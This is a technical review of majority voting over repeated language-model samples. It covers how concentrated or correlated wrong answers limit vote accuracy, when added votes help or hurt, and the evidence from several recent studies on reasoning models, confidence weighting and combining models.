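| Samples | Wrong answers split 20/20/20 | All wrong answers the same (60%) |
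|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 60% | 27% |
| 99 | 99% | 2% |

A single answer is equally likely to be right on both questions. Coverage is also the same, since nine samples include at least one right answer 99% of the time. The questions differ only in how the wrong answers are spread.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples from a set of claims to fact-check. GPT-3.5 judged one claim correctly 67% of the time, so adding votes made the majority more likely to be right. On another claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding votes made that wrong verdict more likely to win.

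*Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) calls a question "aligned" if the model's most likely answer is correct and "misaligned" if it isn't. The paper's claim that a model is inherently unable to answer a misaligned question is too strong, because the model may still be right 40% of the time, even though the correct answer will lose the vote.

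Many wrong votes come from questions the model rarely or never answers correctly. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions with 16 samples each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared in the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the 16 samples could have produced the right answer.

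### How many independent voters is a vote worth?

Votes can also be correlated, meaning that when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. A formula from survey statistics converts a number of correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Survey researchers use it because people in the same household tend to give similar answers, so they learn less from interviewing a whole household than from interviewing the same number of strangers.

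Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average also includes a term for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the average = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The effective number of voters is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

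effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Sixteen voters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4 independent voters. As the number of voters grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at r = 0.2 it never exceeds five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to a panel of different models.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, reports an extreme case in which three calls had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters. A single call was right about 60% of the time. Three independent calls of that accuracy would be expected to produce a correct majority 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

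This seems to conflict with the independence of samples on a fixed question. The difference is whether the question is known. Suppose someone picks a question at random from a mix of easy and hard ones and sees only whether each sample is right. A right first sample suggests that the question is easy, so the second sample is more likely to be right as well. The samples are correlated across the whole set, although they are independent on every question in it. Bay and Yearick show that this correlation is

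r = (variance of the success rate between questions) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average success rate.

### When correlation limits accuracy

The effective number measures how much the share of right votes varies, not how often the majority is right. Two sets of yes-or-no questions show the difference. In set A, the model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 55% chance on the other half. In set B, it has an 85% chance on four fifths of the questions and a 35% chance on the rest. Both sets have an average accuracy of 75%, a variance of 0.04 between questions and therefore a correlation of about 0.21, so 16 votes are equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones in either set.

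| Votes | Set A: half at 95%, half at 55% | Set B: four fifths at 85%, one fifth at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| 7 | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| 15 | 82.7% | 82.2% |
| 101 | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 80.0% |

In set A, the right answer is more likely on every question, so accuracy rises towards 100%, though slowly. In set B, the wrong answer is more likely on a fifth of the questions, and no number of votes can fix those. Aksu proves the general rule for questions with two possible answers. If the chance of a right sample stays above one half in every situation, correlation slows the vote down but does not stop it from reaching the right answer. Otherwise, the final error rate equals the share of situations in which that chance is below one half (leaving aside exact ties).

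*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses a different kind of correlation to show that a limit on the effective number of voters doesn't directly give a limit on accuracy. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. One time in five, they all copy a single voter, and otherwise they vote independently. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.2, so the effective number never exceeds five, and a majority of five independent voters would be right 68% of the time. But a very large group would be right 92% of the time, because its majority is right 60% of the time when everyone copies and almost always when they don't.

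Bay and Yearick therefore use the effective number to describe how precisely samples measure a model's accuracy, and treat the accuracy of the vote separately. If answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, a 30-problem competition can never measure a model's general accuracy more precisely than 150 independent answers to different problems would, however many samples the model writes. A more precise measurement requires more problems.

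### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In set B, adding votes always raises accuracy on the questions where a single answer is right 85% of the time, and always lowers it on those where a single answer is right 35% of the time. Overall accuracy peaks at seven votes and then falls because the gains on the first group run out sooner than the losses on the second.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works this out by adding two votes at a time. Let q be the chance that a sample is right on a given question, and suppose 2n + 1 votes are already in. Two more votes can change the result only if the margin was a single vote. They turn a wrong result into a right one if the right answer was one vote behind and both new votes are right. They do the reverse if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change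 in accuracy on that question:

change = C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n + 1) × (2q − 1)

Here C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below, so it determines whether adding votes raises or lowers accuracy on the question. The middle factor determines how quickly the changes fade. They fade more slowly when q is near one half, because the vote stays close for longer.

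For the easy questions, at 85%, q(1 − q) is 0.1275, and for the hard ones, at 35%, it is 0.2275. In set B, the first two extra votes add 5.2 times as much accuracy on the easy questions as they remove on the hard ones. Each further pair of votes multiplies that ratio by 0.1275/0.2275, or about 0.56, so it falls to 2.9, then 1.6, then 0.92. Total accuracy therefore starts to fall with the fourth pair, when the losses exceed the gains.

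Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of votes in a set like this one. If a share a of the questions are easy, with success rate p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with success rate p₂ below it, then:

best number ≈ 2 × log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For set B, this gives 7.7, close to the peak at seven. The formula applies when accuracy rises and then falls. The paper's theorem about when this happens has some conditions reversed, so it would wrongly predict a steady rise for set B. Accuracy can also fall at first and recover later if the hard questions are far from one half and the easy ones are close to it.

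Chen and colleagues also found the effect in practice. With GPT-3.5, voting accuracy rose and then fell on high-school physics questions and on 500 fact-checking claims, the latter using up to 1,000 calls per claim. Both tests had few answer options. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy often changed direction on multiple-choice questions, while error fell steadily on questions with free-form answers. They suggest that a multiple-choice format concentrates a model's mistakes on a few options, which makes more questions misaligned.

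A few samples per question are not enough to predict such a turn. Liu shows that question sets with the same 75% single-answer accuracy can produce curves that stay flat, rise, fall, or change direction, and that some theoretical sets change direction infinitely often. An evaluation with five samples per question can estimate the accuracy of votes of up to five, but without further assumptions it can't determine what happens with more votes, however many questions it includes.

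### How quickly the vote settles

For an aligned question, Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong vote falls roughly exponentially with the number of samples x. If p₁ and p₂ are now the probabilities of the model's most likely and second most likely answers, the chance of error is at most about

exp(−x(√p₁ − √p₂)²)

The squared term is called the margin. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and the next most likely answer has 20%, the margin is 0.034, and about 20 more samples halve the bound. If the next most likely answer has 38%, halving the bound takes about 2,700 more samples. In experiments with three models, the measured decay rates were nearly proportional to the margin, though somewhat higher than the bound's rate.

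Across a set of questions, error falls much more slowly. The margin shrinks with the square of the gap between the top two probabilities, so x samples are usually enough to identify the most likely answer when the gap is larger than about 1/√x. If very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of questions without a reliable majority also shrinks like 1/√x. Halving the remaining error then takes four times as many samples. Feng and colleagues derived this curve for several artificial sets of questions and found similar power laws on real aligned questions, with exponents that varied between tests.

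This helps explain why researchers give different advice about when to stop sampling. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which bring most of the gain, and Bay and Yearick argue that a vote settles within a few dozen samples. Feng and colleagues' method was still reducing error at around 1,000 samples per question. If a vote over 25 samples is two percentage points below its limit and the square-root rule holds, 75 more samples would raise it by one point. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a sample.

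A program can save samples by drawing more only where the vote is close. One simple test uses the counts of the two leading answers to estimate the chance that the runner-up is actually the more likely answer. With five votes to none, that chance is 1.6%, and with five to three it is 25%. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, repeatedly gives the next sample to a question with an uncertain leader, and relies more on a stricter test as the budget runs out.

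Blend-ASC matched an ordinary vote over 64 samples with 6.8 times fewer samples on average at a temperature of 0.8, and 3.1 times fewer at a temperature of 1. These tests included only aligned questions. On a misaligned question, extra samples make the result worse, so the best number is one. A real program can't distinguish the two kinds of question, and a close vote could occur on either. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) also finds the model's most consistent answer sooner, by using the model's probabilities for every candidate answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

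### The limit of infinitely many samples

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated how accurate voting would be with unlimited samples. They collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open models and assumed that the most common answer would also win an unlimited vote. That assumption could be wrong for problems where the top answers were nearly tied. They also left out answers that a program couldn't read, which raised the scores of some weaker models.

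For the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, they report:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 76.3% |
| Vote over five answers | 85.4% |
| Vote over unlimited answers | 90.0% |
| At least one right answer in five | 91.0% |

The 90% limit for voting means the model's most common answer was right on 27 of the 30 problems. Five votes achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. Coverage with five samples was already slightly above 90% and can keep rising with more samples, while the limit for voting stays at 27 problems.

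Komiyama and colleagues also tested a rule that stops sampling when the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. In one of their examples, it stops after three matching answers. On 500 MATH problems, an average of three samples matched a fixed vote over ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote over 100. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because sampling stops early mostly on easy problems with short solutions.

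Voting can add at most the difference between a model's single-answer accuracy and its limit, which was almost 14 points for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. When a model already gives the right answer nearly every time, voting can add little, so *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) recommends reserving it for hard problems. But a model's most likely answer is also wrong more often on hard problems, so low single-answer accuracy doesn't by itself show that voting will help.

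## How alike are a model's wrong answers, and what does that cost the vote?

Majority voting can still pick the right answer when many of the model's answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered rather than mostly the same. How often they match depends on the model, the format of the question and how long the model reasons before answering.

### Counting matches among wrong answers

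Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures error concentration with a collision index. It is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random from the same question, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give a particular wrong answer a, then:

collision index = sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all the wrong answers / n(n − 1)

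Suppose three of eight samples on the pencil problem give the right answer, 9, and the other five give 59, 59, 56, 56 and 19. The five wrong samples form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, of which four match, so the index is 0.2, and 9 wins with three votes. If the wrong samples were 59 four times and 56 once, 12 of the 20 pairs would match, the index would be 0.6, and 59 would win by four votes to three.

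*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) uses a related quantity to show how concentrated the wrong answers can be before the right answer loses the vote. Let p be the chance that a sample is right and κ the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. The right answer wins a large vote if p > κ(1 − p), or equivalently p > κ/(1 + κ). If the wrong samples split evenly over three options, the right answer needs more than 25% of the samples. If 60% of the wrong samples give one answer, it needs more than 37.5%, and if 75% do, more than about 43%. Raising κ from 60% to 75% therefore changes the result of a large vote only on questions where the right answer gets between 37.5% and about 43% of the samples.

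### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training as well as in how long they reason, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Even with reasoning off, the model usually writes out a solution, and its responses averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 6,300 with reasoning on.

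Two sizes of Qwen3 answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, answering each question eight times in each mode. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 GPQA questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Benchmark and model size (billions of parameters) | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Questions with under half the samples right, off | Same, on |
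|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32 | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32 | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8 | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32 | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8 | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32 | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8 | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
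| MMLU-Pro, 32 | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The index is higher on the multiple-choice tests partly because they have fewer possible wrong answers. On a four-option question, two wrong answers picked at random match a third of the time.

The two modes didn't get the same questions wrong, which could have distorted the comparison. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 questions with reasoning off but to only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions on which both modes had at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few questions left, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124.

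Only four of these nine differences have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so most are uncertain individually. The evidence is that all nine are in the same direction, though they come from two sizes of a single model family. Across the eight models Althoubi tested, every reasoning model had a higher index on MATH-500 than every non-reasoning one. The pattern was slightly less consistent on the multiple-choice tests.

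Althoubi also points out that reasoning cut the number of different answers the smaller model gave on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. That is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers even if its mistakes are no more alike.

### Why the vote lost so little

Reasoning also made the model right more often. On average over the ten comparisons, the share of questions that the model got right in under half of its samples fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi calls these questions the "danger zone" because the vote is almost certain to be right on the others.

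Comparing gains in percentage points can exaggerate how much the concentration of wrong answers weakens voting, because models that start with fewer errors have less room to improve. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight added 3.5 points for the four non-reasoning models, which started at about 86% accuracy, and only 1.1 points for the four reasoning models, which started at about 96%. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the non-reasoning models'.

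Althoubi's most direct test of whether similar errors make voting less accurate used questions that some samples, but fewer than half, answered correctly. Voting found the right answer to 9.8% of these questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference fits the theory, but there were too few questions to rule out chance. The evidence that reasoning makes errors more alike is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this makes voting less accurate.

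### Many small losses and a few large gains

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on two small non-reasoning models, which answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions about 64 times. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen 2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

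Both results are possible because the losses can be small and the gains large. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of being right on each of six questions, where a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, and a 60% chance on each of four others. A single sample is right 33% of the time on average. A very large vote gets the six questions wrong and the four right, for an average of 40%. Voting lowers accuracy on most of the questions, but only by 15 points each, and raises it by 40 points on each of the others.

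The share of questions harmed makes voting look more damaging than it is. On a question where the chance of a right answer falls from 15% to zero, the user would probably have received a wrong answer anyway. Suppose a model guesses among four options, with a slight random bias toward one of them on each question. That option is wrong three quarters of the time, so a large vote would lower the chance of a right answer on 75% of questions without changing average accuracy. Llama's single-answer accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it is unsurprising that voting harmed 65.7% of questions.

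Voting's benefit to Qwen is also doubtful. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and kept 151 for testing them. On those 151, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with either one sample or 64.

Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which questions a vote would harm. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right on 52.5% of questions, compared with 27.7% when between 50% and 75% agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 33.3%, so higher agreement didn't mean higher accuracy.

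Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It came within 0.2 points of the accuracy of always voting over 64, with about a third fewer samples. But it could do little about the harm, because it returns the most common answer in either case. Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have given 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are somewhat too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it.

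### How often high agreement is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each student wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. These are the results on GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Most common answer right | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
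|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than the mini model's did, but they were no more accurate. Across both benchmarks and all the models, the correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement is a real but weak sign that an answer is right. Even so, a rule that used agreement to decide when to stop sampling reduced the number of samples by 60% with no increase in errors.

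The 48% figure may not hold for every use of GPT-4.1. The students didn't test that model with a step-by-step prompt, and such a prompt made high agreement more trustworthy for the mini model. They also didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement than the mini model at the same accuracy.

Different prompts often led to the same error. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested it. Ding suspects that a few of these questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. A faulty key would also raise Althoubi's collision index, because a model that always answers such a question correctly would appear to repeat the same mistake.

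### Agreement that comes from the order of the options

Models can favour an option because of its place in the list. All the samples in an ordinary vote are given the options in the same order, so they share this bias, which increases their agreement. To measure it, Ding gave two models 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time.

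GPT-4.1 mini's vote accuracy fell from 50% with the answer options in their original order to 29% in the new orders, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, these drops could be partly chance. Mini's most common answer stayed the same in all the orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%, which is more telling than the drops in accuracy. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, while an unbiased model would choose it about 25% of the time.

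Position can't be the main reason that reasoning makes errors more alike, because Althoubi found the same rise on mathematics problems without options.

### Errors repeated in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all match it in meaning. The study tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which voting cannot fix, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

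The number of errors that meet this definition depends on the temperature, which Tan and colleagues set at 0.5. If lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a wrong token's probability from 80% to 94%, the chance that 15 samples all repeat it rises from 3.5% to about 40%.

Methods that look for disagreement can't find self-consistent errors. One of them, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one from Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it picked out the wrong one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent (guessing would give 50%). It fails almost by definition, because unanimous samples have no spread, while some right answers vary a little. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better, but its rate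 also fell, from 92% to 79%.

Diffusion language models also repeat errors, although they don't write from left to right. They start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 78 questions on which such models were stably wrong, nearly always giving the same answer in all 20 runs. These made up 13.4% of the errors, so most errors were less stable.

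### Can confident samples count for more?

A vote could give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, or 280 combinations. The methods used signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the model's judgement of its answer. None was significantly better than an ordinary vote once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.

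Weighted and ordinary votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the ordinary vote was right in the other 43.7% of disagreements, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why weighting votes by answer probability does so little. Even when a Qwen 2.5 7B sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter more than 700 million times the probability of the next best. The model writes the letter after a solution that leads to it, so little uncertainty remains by then.

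The same signal did carry some information when Bahuguna compared samples from different questions. About 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones passed a high confidence threshold. Among samples on the same question, Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong ones. A vote chooses among samples on the same question, so a signal that mainly separates easy questions from hard ones can't improve it.

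A signal's meaning can also depend on whether reasoning is on. Althoubi combined six signals into one score for Qwen3-8B and found that a higher answer probability raised an answer's score with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. The weight on answer probability depends on the other five signals, so this doesn't show that a higher probability would indicate a wrong answer if used alone.

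### Do the samples influence one another?

Wrong samples may match because the model is more likely to give one wrong answer than any other, so independent samples often produce it. They may also match because the samples in a batch share something else, such as the wording of the prompt. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the agreement the first explanation accounts for.

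The researchers used questions that a model had answered in several batches. Whenever a wrong answer won the vote in a batch, they estimated the model's answer probabilities from the other batches on the same question. They then simulated votes by drawing each sample independently from those probabilities. They kept the simulated votes that a wrong answer won, and compared the winner's average share in them with its share in the real batches.

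In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, simulated independent draws reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then used one fixed procedure to collect new samples from five open models. On these samples, the simulated draws reproduced nearly all the agreement on both benchmarks.

Differences between the prompts of Ding's students are a likely explanation for the gap. If one student's prompt makes 12 the most common wrong answer and another's makes it 30, the average over their batches looks more scattered than either batch alone. A simulation that let the model's preferences vary between batches produced more than enough agreement to account for the AIME results. But the two datasets differed in both the models and the sampling procedure, so we can't tell from the data which caused the gap.

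For a fixed prompt, these results agree with Bay and Yearick's finding that attempts at the same problem are close to independent. The results don't explain why the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one.

### Different reasoning can lead to the same answer

Solutions can differ in wording, method or final answer. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates differences in wording from differences in method. It counts two solutions as different approaches only if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or look at it from a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry.

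A majority vote counts only final answers. Ten solutions may use ten different methods and all end in 9, which is the best possible result if 9 is right, even though the answers have no diversity. If ten solutions use the same method but make different arithmetic slips, they may end in ten different wrong answers, and just two more solutions with the right answer would win the vote. Varied reasoning therefore helps a vote only if it spreads out the wrong answers or makes the right answer more common.

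Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the reasoning behind matching wrong answers. One AIME problem asks for the sum of all the radii at which a circle with a given centre is tangent to a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Of 32 samples from Qwen3-8B, nine kept only the first radius and answered 9, and four kept only the second and answered 41. Six found one radius, included its negative as well, and added the two to get 0.

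A language model then judged whether pairs of wrong solutions shared the same basic error. On 94% of the problems, pairs with the same wrong answer were more likely to share an error than pairs with different wrong answers. So a high collision index usually means that the model keeps making the same mistake, at least in mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, unrelated mistakes can more easily lead to the same option.

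### Why errors might become more alike

Part of the rise in concentration could come from longer reasoning or a larger model removing random slips. Suppose that out of 20 samples on the pencil problem, ten are right, five misread the question and give 59, and five contain arithmetic slips that lead to five different answers. The collision index is 20/90, or 0.22. If better checking fixes the slips but not the misreading, 15 samples are right and the other five all give 59. The index has risen to 1, although the vote is now safer. This would fit both Althoubi's results and those of Tan and colleagues, and it would help explain why such a clear rise in the index harmed the vote so little.

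Reasoning may also preserve a mistake the model would have made without it. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for a direct answer and then had it solve the same question with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 62% of the time on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. They also report that wrong samples clustered more on the same answers in larger models and in models trained for reasoning.

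Reinforcement learning is another possible cause, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever reasoning led to a right answer. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, compared models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions with the same models after further reinforcement learning. They had each model continue 200 partly written solutions to AIME problems, 128 times each, and used a language model to group continuations that meant the same thing.

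After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B produced on average about two fewer groups of continuations per solution, and Gemma 3 12B about eight fewer. The largest group's share of the continuations grew by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively. In separate tests on four model families, the models' preferences between different ideas became stronger, so the narrowing affected ideas as well as wording.

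In an experiment with mazes, reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when a program blocked moves into walls, the model with this training solved only 39.2% of mazes, compared with 62.6% for the model without it. The training had taught the model to avoid illegal moves but made it less likely to try other legal routes. On the mathematics problems, reinforcement learning made models better at recovering from an irrelevant step inserted into a solution.

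Neither study shows that reinforcement learning makes a model's wrong final answers more alike. Saha and colleagues started from correct solutions and measured how the reasoning continued. Althoubi compared two modes that used the same trained weights, though training could still have shaped how the model behaves when its reasoning mode is on.

Narrower reasoning can also reduce coverage. In a small experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised single-answer accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered coverage with 64 samples from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop could be a single problem out of 30. Losing a rare right answer lowers coverage, but it doesn't change a vote that the answer would have lost anyway.

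### Small gains near the ceiling

In *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*, Loo (2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples per question. Another model read the samples and chose the response most consistent with the rest, instead of simply counting votes.

On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 1.6 points there, but its accuracy declined slightly beyond 15 samples. On HotpotQA, it gained 0.4 points with 20 samples. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is one question. Token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

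Loo attributes the flattening to overlap between the reasoning paths, but the results don't show whether the cause was overlap or a shortage of errors to fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 2% of questions wrong before voting. Three samples removed 60% of those errors and 15 removed 80%, a larger share than voting removed for any of Althoubi's models on MATH-500. The gain looks small because the model made so few errors to begin with, and a harder benchmark would better test whether the samples overlap.

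*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports larger changes on 100 GSM8K problems. A vote over five samples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. The starting score of 78% is implausibly low for either model, since the much older GPT-4 scored 95.5% on this benchmark in Huang and colleagues' tests. Mehta limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used a program to extract the answers, so many of the answers counted in the votes may have been cut off or misread.

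## Can other models or better selection rescue a failing vote?

More samples can't rescue a vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. A remedy has to make the correct answer the most common one, or choose by something other than vote count. Researchers have tried making one model's samples more varied, polling several models, letting copies of a model debate, and selecting answers with trained programs or confidence scores.

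### More variety from one model

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied, but it doesn't necessarily change which answer wins the vote. Suppose a model writes its answer as a single token, with a probability of 50% for the most likely wrong answer, 30% for the right one and 5% for each of four others. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 33%, 25% and 10% each. The wrong answer still leads, because temperature never changes the order of the options at a single step.

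Raising the temperature can change the ranking of the final answers if several lines of reasoning lead to the same one. In the pencil problem, suppose the model has five possible first steps. One, with a probability of 50%, leads to 59. Three, with 15% each, lead to the right answer, 9, and the last leads to a different answer. At T = 1, 59 wins by 50% to 45%. At T = 2, 9 wins by 56% to 34%. If 9 and 59 were swapped, raising the temperature would make the wrong answer win.

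Varied prompts help if they spread out the wrong answers. Suppose two prompts each produce the right answer in 40% of samples, but one produces the wrong answer 59 in 45% and the other produces the wrong answer 56 in 45%. The right answer loses under either prompt alone. If half the samples come from each prompt and the other errors are scattered, the right answer wins with 40%, because 59 and 56 each get only about 23%. If both prompts favour 59, it still wins when they are mixed. Such shared errors may be common, since GPT-4.1 often repeated an error under different students' prompts in Ding's data.

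Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On GSM8K, this lowered the average accuracy of a single answer from 87.1% to 80.5%, but the accuracy of the vote fell only from 94.0% to 93.7%. On medical questions, roles such as doctor and psychologist left single answers about as accurate as before but raised the vote from 79.4% to 82.4%. This gain amounts to eight questions out of 272, so it could be chance.

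### Polling different models

Several models could outvote a mistake that one model keeps making, if the others don't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on a leaderboard with 349 models and 60% of the time on one with 71. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

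Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this agreement, as they could with repeated samples from one model.

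Coverage limits the accuracy of selecting from repeated samples, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies the same limit to answers from different models. If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, and these are the same questions for all of them, no vote or other rule that returns one of their answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
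|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Questions that every model got wrong | 5.2% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 94.8% | 100% |

Chen concludes that shared failures limit what combining models can achieve on MATH-500, while the difficulty on GPQA-Diamond is picking the right answer. But the best model also fell short of the ceiling on MATH-500, by 11 points, so selection matters on both benchmarks.

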